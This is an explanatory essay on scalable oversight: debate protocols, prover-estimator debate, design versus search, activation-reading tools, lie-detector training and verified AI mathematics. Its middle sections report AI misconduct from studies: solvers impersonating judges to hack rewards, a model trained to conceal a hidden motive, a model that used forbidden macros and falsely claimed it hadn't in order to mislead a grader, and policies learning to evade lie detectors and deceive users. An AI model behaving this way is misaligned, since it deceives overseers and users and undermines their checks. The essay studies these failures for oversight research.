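*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments on debate. Early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate often helped because it brought out quotations from the text. When nothing was hidden, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger test without a hidden text.

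The 507 human judgements concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. The debaters knew more than the participants but had no secret source. By design, about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. The table compares people with AI judges, but the experimenters gave the AI judges no such beliefs.

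| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, and so was Gemma's decline. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might argue for either side, did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected some mistakes that one-sided advice did not. But 57.6% is a poor score on a question with two possible answers. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised it to 65.3%.

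People also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Jargon, padding and similar devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup closer to ordinary reviewing. A strong model attempted a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model, which could see the problem and the whole solution, judged whether the solution was correct. The study scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it handles correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with hearing only from the solver, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points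 in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

Judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. This is valuable in training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards bad work. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost nothing. These results fit earlier findings, cited by Elasky and colleagues, that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invent problems.

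### Training with an assisted judge

Improved accuracy on a fixed set of answers may not last through training, because the policy can learn to exploit the evaluator's remaining mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge saw each written solution but neither the correct answer nor the solver's private reasoning. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic. The solver's reward was the share of eight judge votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

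On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The larger benefit came later in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That stability matters because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

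The critic needed a word limit because, in early runs without one, it won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a short limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. In a separate experiment, they trained critics using the correct answers. One learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but another made slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth.

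### Does help work when the gap in ability is wide?

To keep working, assistance has to help evaluators who are much weaker than the systems they judge. A wide gap in ability gives the assistant more to contribute but also makes its claims harder to check.

Elasky and colleagues found that the benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic had almost no advantage. The judges also checked less when they had a critic. Without a critic, one model independently verified 67–82% of the solutions it judged correctly, but with one it verified only 16–31%, because it summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

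Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. A critic alone helped this weaker judge less, but letting the solver reply to the critique brought the judge's accuracy almost back to what the stronger judge had achieved with one critique. The extra round helped even though critics facing the weak judge made up quotations and solvers replied in capital letters.

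The format of AI assistance may need to suit the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered two stronger judges' accuracy by 3.7% and 2.8%. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Engels and others compared four kinds of oversight game. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method did worse as the system grew stronger.

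These results suggest that help from a stronger model can improve a weaker judge's verdicts and make them harder to exploit, but only if the judge can still test the helper's claims. Most of the tasks had answers that the experimenters could look up, so the results are weaker evidence about work that nobody can check.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the debate about the footbridge because he could find the bad table. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often keep the error hidden. The debater can build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

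One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is extremely hard to factor. A quick test can show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater says it is prime and splits the argument into two claims, that it has no prime factors below some number $X$ and that it has none above $X$. The honest debater knows that one claim must be false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If they pick one of the two ranges at random and keep dividing it, they will almost certainly end up examining a range that contains no factors.

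The honest debater could win here by explaining why finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. But in the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano couldn't find a reliable way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones. Both kinds of argument were long, and one bad step could make either fail. Suppose the bridge report contains 1,000 calculations and one is wrong. If nobody knows where to look, someone who checks 50 at random has a 95% chance of missing the error and seeing only correct calculations, as they would in a sound report.

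This is consistent with the PSPACE theorem because the theorem assumes the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic limits, people can essentially trust only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify. They had hoped that clever debaters could guide a judge through arguments far too large for anyone to check in full.

### Prover-estimator debate

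Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing what the opponent has to do. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to give sensible probabilities:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability for the claim.
2. Alice breaks the claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, including how their truth is related.
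3. Alice chooses a smaller claim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

If Bob is wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to his error, and if he is wrong in the other direction, she loses. In each round before the last, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. In the last round, it compares his estimate with the person's judgement.

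Suppose the report has ten chapters and both debaters know that exactly one contains a fatal error, but not which. Bob gives each chapter a 90% chance of being sound. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and once in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9. Her average gain is

$$0.9\times 0.1 - 0.1\times 0.9 = 0.$$

Saying "too high" also earns her nothing on average. Alice no longer gains by hiding the error, because she can't find a mistake in Bob's probabilities either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't usefully distinguish from the truth, using computation comparable to hers if each round has only a few smaller claims. The computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of smaller claims per round.

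But Bob can use the same estimates against an honest report in which all ten chapters are sound. He can insist that one chapter is bad even though his estimate for each is off by only ten percentage points. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. When all ten chapters have to be sound, $\rho$ is 10, so a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. (The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a later version corrected this.)

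Arguments based on many pieces of evidence can do better. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority means overturning a quarter of the favorable studies, so $\rho$ is 4. The honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 when $\rho$ is 4 but only 1/10,000 when $\rho$ is 10. Bob needs much more computing power to keep a dishonest prover's payoff below 1/10,000 than to keep it below 1/256.

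Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should distrust unstable arguments, which depend on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. Alice could support her case for the bridge with several independent simulations and a load test, so that one mistake wouldn't matter. The protocol is cautious, since a dishonest prover gains little even when the argument is unstable. But it will also reject some long, correct arguments, and it is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments.

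### Errors that build up and knowledge without arguments

Mistakes could also pass from one helper agent to the next. If each agent in a chain of 20 preserved 99% of the reliability of the one before, the last would have about 82% of the original. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether errors accumulate like this. They suggest using several agents at each stage and training some to look for mistakes, so that small errors shrink. If people could bound the errors, they could argue by induction that every agent in the chain is trustworthy.

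Elasky and colleagues' study gives some reason for concern. When a critic improved the judge's verdicts, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. The judge seemed to adopt most of the critic's judgements, which helps when the critic is right but gives little protection against its errors. The study involved only one stage of assistance, so it can't show what would happen over many.

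Christiano helped invent both amplification and debate, but by 2020 he doubted that either would be enough alone. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising over many examples. Debate is designed to check reasoning. It helps less with intuitions like the programmer's hunch about code, which even the programmer can't break into steps for a reviewer to check. Much of a model's inaccessible information may be of this kind.

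Irving and colleagues anticipated that debate might make systems weaker in this way. They replied that people may not want to rely on answers that nobody can explain, and that waiting for systems that can explain themselves could be worth a modest delay. This is persuasive only if developers are able to wait, and Christiano's worry about competition casts doubt on that. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, for many important decisions, people will have to find either a class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably identify or grounds for trusting what a model has learned from its data.

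## The case for design and for looking inside the model

Engineers trust a bridge or an engine partly because they know what its parts do. In *Search versus design*, Flint (2020) argues that the products of search lack this basis for trust, and proposes automating design so that it too can use large amounts of computing power.

Flint describes design as a loop with two phases. In *construction*, an engineer combines familiar materials until something works. In *factorisation*, the engineer rearranges the result into parts that are easy to describe. A programmer might begin with one long, tangled function, then move some of it into a separate function with the description "give this an objective and a starting point, and it returns a minimum". The programmer can then use that part without remembering how it works. Too little factorisation leaves a tangled system that nobody can safely change.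 But a team that divides up a system before building any of it is guessing, because engineers learn about their materials by building.

Three definitions make this more precise:

- A *helpful story* is an account of a thing that is both simple and accurate. It is accurate if people who treat the thing as if it were that simple don't come to harm or get a surprise.
- An *abstraction layer* is a thing together with a helpful story about it.
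- A *comprehensible artifact* is an abstraction layer whose parts are also comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of construction joining them.

A car meets the third definition. The car, its engine and the engine's parts each have a simple story, so a person can check the whole car without understanding much at once. The cat-or-dog classifier meets only the second definition. Its story is that a photograph goes in and a probability comes out, but nobody can divide the network into parts with stories of their own.

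A simple explanation can also be wrong. While writing a small program to set up cloud-computing projects, Flint got an error code that usually means access is forbidden. The service returned that code because the project didn't exist yet, but Flint spent some time changing how the program logged in.

On this account, search builds a policy without dividing it into clearly separated parts. Trial and error gains nothing from such parts, and most policies in a large hypothesis space lack them. Even if a search began with a network that had them, each gradient step would probably make the separation less clear. This describes neural networks well, but whether it applies to other policies depends on the hypothesis space. AlphaEvolve searched among programs, and the rule it found for Google's data centres was short enough for engineers to read.

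### A network that sorts and a program that sorts

Flint's main example is sorting whole numbers in a setting where one mistake would kill many people. The task suits search unusually well because everyone agrees what a sorted list is, the evaluator is perfect, a computer can generate unlimited examples, and the engineer knows what inputs are possible.

Suppose an engineer trains a network to sort lists of up to 20 numbers, and it then sorts ten million new lists of the same kind without a mistake. With 95% confidence, its error rate on such lists is below about 1 in 3.3 million. But the test doesn't cover lists of 21 numbers, or numbers larger than any in the test. It also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible lists of up to 20 numbers. Twenty different numbers can appear in $20! \approx 2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, and checking them all at a million a second would take about 77,000 years.

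The alternative is to write a program, such as this one in Python:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    result = []
    for x in numbers:
        i = 0
        while i < len(result) and result[i] <= x:
            i += 1
        result.insert(i, x)
    return result
```

The program takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in a new list, `result`. We can show that it always works by using the claim that after $k$ numbers, `result` contains exactly those $k$ numbers in ascending order.

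1. The claim is true at the start, when $k=0$ and the list is empty.
2. Suppose it is true after $k$ numbers. The inner loop moves past every entry that is no larger than the next number, $x$, and stops at the first larger entry or at the end of the list. Everything before that point is at most $x$. Everything after it is larger than $x$, because the list was already in order. Putting $x$ there keeps the list in order and loses nothing, so the claim is true after $k+1$ numbers.
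3. The inner loop always stops, because $i$ rises by one each time and can't pass the end of the list.

By induction, the program sorts lists of any length, including ones nobody has tested, provided that the computer has enough memory and runs Python correctly.

To trust the network as much, Flint would examine the calculations in each layer, watch how numbers pass through it, write down what each piece seemed to do and try to explain the whole. In effect, Flint would be trying to recover a design from something found by search. Flint doesn't suggest replacing all machine learning with hand-written programs.

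Flint compares this with aircraft approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration relies on both tests of a new aircraft and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works. Flint argues that people should expect the same for advanced AI, and that tests alone are enough only for simple things.

Such a description is hard to write for a finished network. Flint admired work by the researcher Chris Olah and colleagues, who found parts of an image classifier that detect a car by combining wheels and windows. But Flint noted that years of effort had explained only small pieces of networks with a simple job. Another group trained medical-diagnosis networks so that a decision tree could approximate their answers. In one task the tree agreed with the network on only 85–90% of test cases, and it didn't describe how the network reached its answers.

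Flint would instead build a system and its instruction manual together, and reject systems for which no good manual exists. This allows more complexity than the approach of computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who favours models simple enough to understand on sight. Rudin argues that such models often lose little or no accuracy, because many models usually score close to the best on a finite dataset, and some of them are likely to be interpretable.

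### The 2020 replies

Commenters had already raised the main objections under *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. One, making the argument of "The Bitter Lesson", wrote that AI hadn't gone very well until people began to use search on a very large scale. Flint thought this was a fair summary of the previous 20 years, with exceptions such as the self-driving cars of the time, which used search mainly for perception and parts of planning.

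Christiano agreed that search was far ahead, but hoped AI systems might become the designers, so that design could also benefit from large amounts of computing power. He said it was completely unclear whether this would be enough for design to beat search. He kept working on search partly because he thought dangerous forms of it would probably be involved even if most AI came to rely on design.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, questioned how much design could achieve. He argued that even if people designed a learning system and understood every part of it, once it read a book it would contain ideas that nobody had put there. Finding out what those ideas were would be much like interpreting a trained network. Flint answered that people could design the basic architecture, which would then use search to make sense of the world. Byrnes replied that he spent most of his time on an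 architecture with a readable, hand-written learning algorithm, and that the safety problems were still very hard, including the problem of inaccessible information. He thought an unreadable learning algorithm would make them harder.

Byrnes's objection is strong because ordinary training already has this form. Gradient descent is a short procedure that people designed and understand, and the difficulty lies in the trained model it produces.

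Most real systems mix design and search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has a trained network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. People wrote the procedure that uses those estimates to look ahead and supplied the rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, learned its own model of the game. One commenter argued that learning this part improved play only somewhat, whereas a Go program with no search would be far weaker. If designing some parts of a system by hand sacrifices little performance, it may be worth doing for those parts.

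Another commenter objected that nearly everything is then a mixture of design and search, since people also write the learning algorithms, and couldn't see how AlphaZero helped with Christiano's problem. The first commenter accepted that only biological evolution is search at every level. The important feature of a designed part is that there is a reason to expect it to work. In AlphaZero, the rules explain why the program never plays an illegal move, but nothing comparable explains why the network rates one position above another.

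### Adding internal evidence to the evaluation

A middle course is to keep the search but let the evaluator use more than the policy's outputs. As a network processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called its *activations*. An ordinary evaluator scores an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as $\hat R(x,y)$. An evaluator that also reads the activations $h$ could compute $\hat R(x,y,h)$, and so give different scores to two policies that answer identically. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out this approach.

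Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has used one such method to examine models before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two further language models to work as a pair:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record an activation $h$ from one of its layers.
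2. The first model, the verbaliser, receives $h$ and writes a description $z$ in English.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both models to make the error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ small.

The idea is that if someone can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must contain much of the activation's information. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

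Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the descriptions were useful on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been given documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained to act on 47 of those biases and conceal this. An AI auditor had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. It could not see the data that had created the motive in either case.

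This is evidence that internal information can reveal an aim the model conceals, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The choice of layer also mattered. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions often named individual habits but not the idea connecting them.

The same method can help people judge how far to trust a test. On a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions indicated 16% of the time that Claude recognised it was being evaluated, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they made the tests more realistic. It also rose when they pushed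 the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are reusable shortcuts in code. It used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's written output mentioned neither.

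### How reliable are the descriptions?

The verbaliser is also a product of search, and its score is a proxy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares one list of numbers with another, and doesn't measure whether the description is true. Some descriptions quote phrases that weren't in the text. Readers can catch those mistakes by looking at it, but they can't check a claim about what the model was thinking that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions, and try to confirm them by other means.

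In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book or the age group of a blogger. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations evidently held information that the model didn't use when asked directly. This is a modest version of what Christiano wanted, but Bazzani and Mossing could confirm it only because they already had the answers.

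Every measure improved over the first 100 rounds of training, but some then declined even though the reconstruction score kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding an activation can displace details useful to an auditor. Adding a reward for true claims about the text made the descriptions more accurate, but applying it for too long made them vague.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that even a description that allows good reconstruction may not capture what the model is sensitive to. It proposes changing the model so that its activations are easier to decode, instead of relying on a better reader. This is closer to Flint's proposal to build the system and its manual together.

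### Training against a lie detector

Developers can use a detector to inspect a finished model, or they can make it part of the score that training maximises. If they train against the detector, the search may find an honest model or a dishonest one that the detector misses.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested which happens. Cundy and Gleave created 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether there have been problems with the app's recommendations. The assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive reply denies that anything unusual happened. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the conversations to train a detector that reads a language model's activations. In the rest, a truthful reply scored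 1, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. The extra point for a missed lie represents reviewers' preference for the deceptive reply when they don't realise it is deceptive.

If the detector catches a fraction $q$ of lies, whatever they are, the average reward for lying is

$$2(1-q) - q = 2-3q,$$

which is less than the reward for honesty once $q$ is above one-third. So even a poor detector would make honesty pay if the model couldn't choose its lies. But a model that finds a kind of lie the detector misses earns 2 points every time.

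Cundy and Gleave trained models with GRPO, which lets the model try out its own replies, and some of the resulting policies deceived users more than 85% of the time. Others were honest, because the detector caught enough lies or because a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. A method that learned only from replies already in the dataset kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Training on a detector is therefore more dangerous when the detector is weak and the search explores widely.

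In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different goal, reducing false statements. A stronger model with web search labelled claims as supported or false, and small classifiers called *probes* learned to predict such labels from the activations of Gemma-3-12B. Training then rewarded Gemma for retracting or correcting claims that the probes flagged. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward by changing how it represented falsehoods internally. It could still have found wording that misled the probes.

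The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the improvement came from the monitoring and corrections, including choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections. The trained model's own greater accuracy accounted for 10 of the 58 percentage points. The labels came from facts that a model could look up, so the result doesn't show whether such probes are reliable on claims that nobody can check.

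Some safety researchers call training on internal evidence "the most forbidden technique", because it could teach models to evade the tools people use to inspect them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defends studying it in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda doesn't know whether using it on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it could plausibly be very helpful and that researchers should find out.

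Goodfire, the company where Prasad and colleagues work, has a broader aim that it calls *intentional design*: to divide a model into parts with known meanings, use those meanings to predict what the model would learn from each training example, and intervene when it would learn the wrong thing. This would bring something like Flint's factorisation into the search itself. Critics reply that unless people understand all the parts, training will put the unwanted behaviour into the ones they don't understand. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training altogether, like a held-out test.

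### Shen's case for black-box testing

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that people don't need to look inside a model to trust it. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually come to trust the device.

Shen defines what people trust a model to do with a *trust contract*, which specifies the inputs the model will face, the tasks that measure its behaviour and what counts as success. The model's trustworthiness is the probability that it will fulfil the contract, given the available evidence about its behaviour. Someone who can run the model on any task and any data can collect that evidence, so interpretability isn't necessary. Shen argues that it isn't sufficient for complicated systems either. Software engineers test programs as well as reading them, and regulators want trials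 of a drug as well as a theory of how it works. An explanation may also be wrong, so people have to decide whether to trust it as well as the model.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers looked for the causes of odd behaviour by editing prompts and running the model again. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30. They then gave another model the original conversation and asked whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not improve that model's predictions. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the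 prompt that caused it, but stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

Internal tools have done better at finding secrets. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested models that answer questions about another model's activations. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, these question-answering models matched or beat the best methods that used only inputs and outputs. Karvonen and colleagues caution that researchers deliberately trained the models in such tests to hide something narrow, so success may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

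Shen's argument works well when people can write the contract down and sample the conditions it covers. It is weaker for the diamond in the vault, where nobody can compute from the reporter's answers whether they are true. When a contract is hard to specify, Shen proposes working harder to define it, but that doesn't help if nobody knows the right answer. Testing on any data is also possible only in principle, as the sorting network shows. If a model can recognise a test, more tests of the same kind may not predict what it does in use.

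The two sides are closer than the paper's subtitle suggests. Shen grants that interpretability can reduce the data people need and can help when a contract is vague. Shen also accepts facts about how a network is built as evidence. For example, a choice of layers can guarantee that the order of the inputs won't affect the output, which is the kind of assurance Flint wants from design.

### Where design stands now

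AI can now do some of the work that Flint hoped to automate. A person writes a formal specification, and a model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets it. A small, trusted piece of software checks every step of the proof. If the proof passes, people don't need to trust or understand the model that wrote it. For sorting, the specification has two conditions:

- each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it;
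- the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input, with the same repetitions.

If the engineer forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Verification therefore moves much of the difficulty into writing the specification.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language built for verification, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. These results date from September 2025, and models have since become much better at writing proofs. Search may still produce a program that is provably correct but hard to understand, so people can sometimes have the assurance that design provides without an explanation of how the program works.

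Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. Their framework has three parts:

1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that people can check.

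The system could be a black box, as long as the verifier checks what it does. The British research agency ARIA has since funded a £59 million programme to develop the idea, initially under Dalrymple's direction.

The main objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model. A proof that a robot arm will stay within a marked area can rest on well-understood mechanics, but nobody has a comparable model of how a persuasive message will affect a society. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model this way, and that people couldn't measure the starting conditions precisely enough even with such a model. The proposal's defenders can answer that a cautious model may allow for uncertainty and still give a useful bound. This seems most promising for systems with a narrow job.

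In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues propose a different approach, a *Scientist AI* that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would consider many theories at once, so it would remain uncertain when several fit the evidence. People could use it for research, or to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

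The design aims to score a model on how well it explains evidence instead of how well it pleases an evaluator, which would remove one reason for it to simulate the evaluator. But people may still prefer AI that acts for them, and they could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. Byrnes's objection also applies, because the networks that generate the theories and estimate the probabilities would still come from training. People would need reason to believe that those networks had learned to do what the design requires.

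## Is a good solution still easier to check than to produce?

The less people can rely on checking results, the more they need internal tools or designed systems. Verifier's law is Wei's claim that the most checkable tasks are the easiest to train on. The law is most promising if plenty of valuable work is much easier to check than to do, but Flint doubted that sophisticated work would be. By late 2026, AI was producing large quantities of proofs, physics calculations and software, and people had begun to find out how hard each of them is to check.

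### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which can take specialists months if the proof is long. Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, makes this mechanical. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c :=
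  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨a, ha⟩, ⟨b, hb⟩ => ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines state that if $m$ is twice some whole number $a$, and $n$ is twice some whole number $b$, then $m+n=2c$ for some $c$. The last two lines prove this by taking $a+b$ as the value of $c$, replacing $m$ with $2a$ and $n$ with $2b$, and using the rule that $2(a+b)=2a+2b$.

Lean checks this in two stages:

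1. It expands the proof into elementary logical steps. The software that does this is complicated, but a mistake here can't let a bad proof through, because the next stage would catch it.
2. A much smaller program, the kernel, tests every step against a fixed set of rules. If any step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, and the list shows whether the author used the placeholder `sorry` to skip a step.

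People still have to read the statement. If the author had left out the last 2, the theorem would be only that $m+n=c$ for some $c$. That is true of any two numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls the result of such a mistake "a theorem that is true and off target".

The local smoothing conjecture shows how much harder a proof can be to produce than to check. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is roughly that waves can focus most extremely only for a short time, so there is much less focusing at a typical moment than at the worst one. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 35 years when OpenAI announced in October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its models had done so. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), the proof covers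 every dimension and relies on a new auxiliary differential equation. It also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, because both follow from local smoothing. The models produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, which a computer can check, was ready the next day.

Some statements are much harder to read. OpenAI's models also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the standard model of particle physics, exists as a rigorous theory. A committee of physicists and mathematicians examined the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They explain that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly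 too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that the submission didn't properly credit earlier work, which Lean can't detect.

Many AI proofs also come without a formal version. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the results without a formal version could have problems. Experts have to check proofs without a formal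 version by reading them.

### What the Fields medallists object to

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Terence Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding.

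Famous problems used to be a good measure of understanding because their solutions reliably required new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas, sometimes for decades, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists think companies are disrupting this process by using famous problems as benchmarks, because hurried announcements leave no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. They also worry about students, who traditionally developed their skills by working on such problems.

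This differs from reward hacking because the evaluator makes no mistake and the proof is correct. Solving problems was a good proxy because of how human mathematicians work, and it became a worse one when AI began to solve problems differently.

In October, OpenAI's models also disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard. But as 张 reports, finding better algorithms and making them useful in practice will take much more research.

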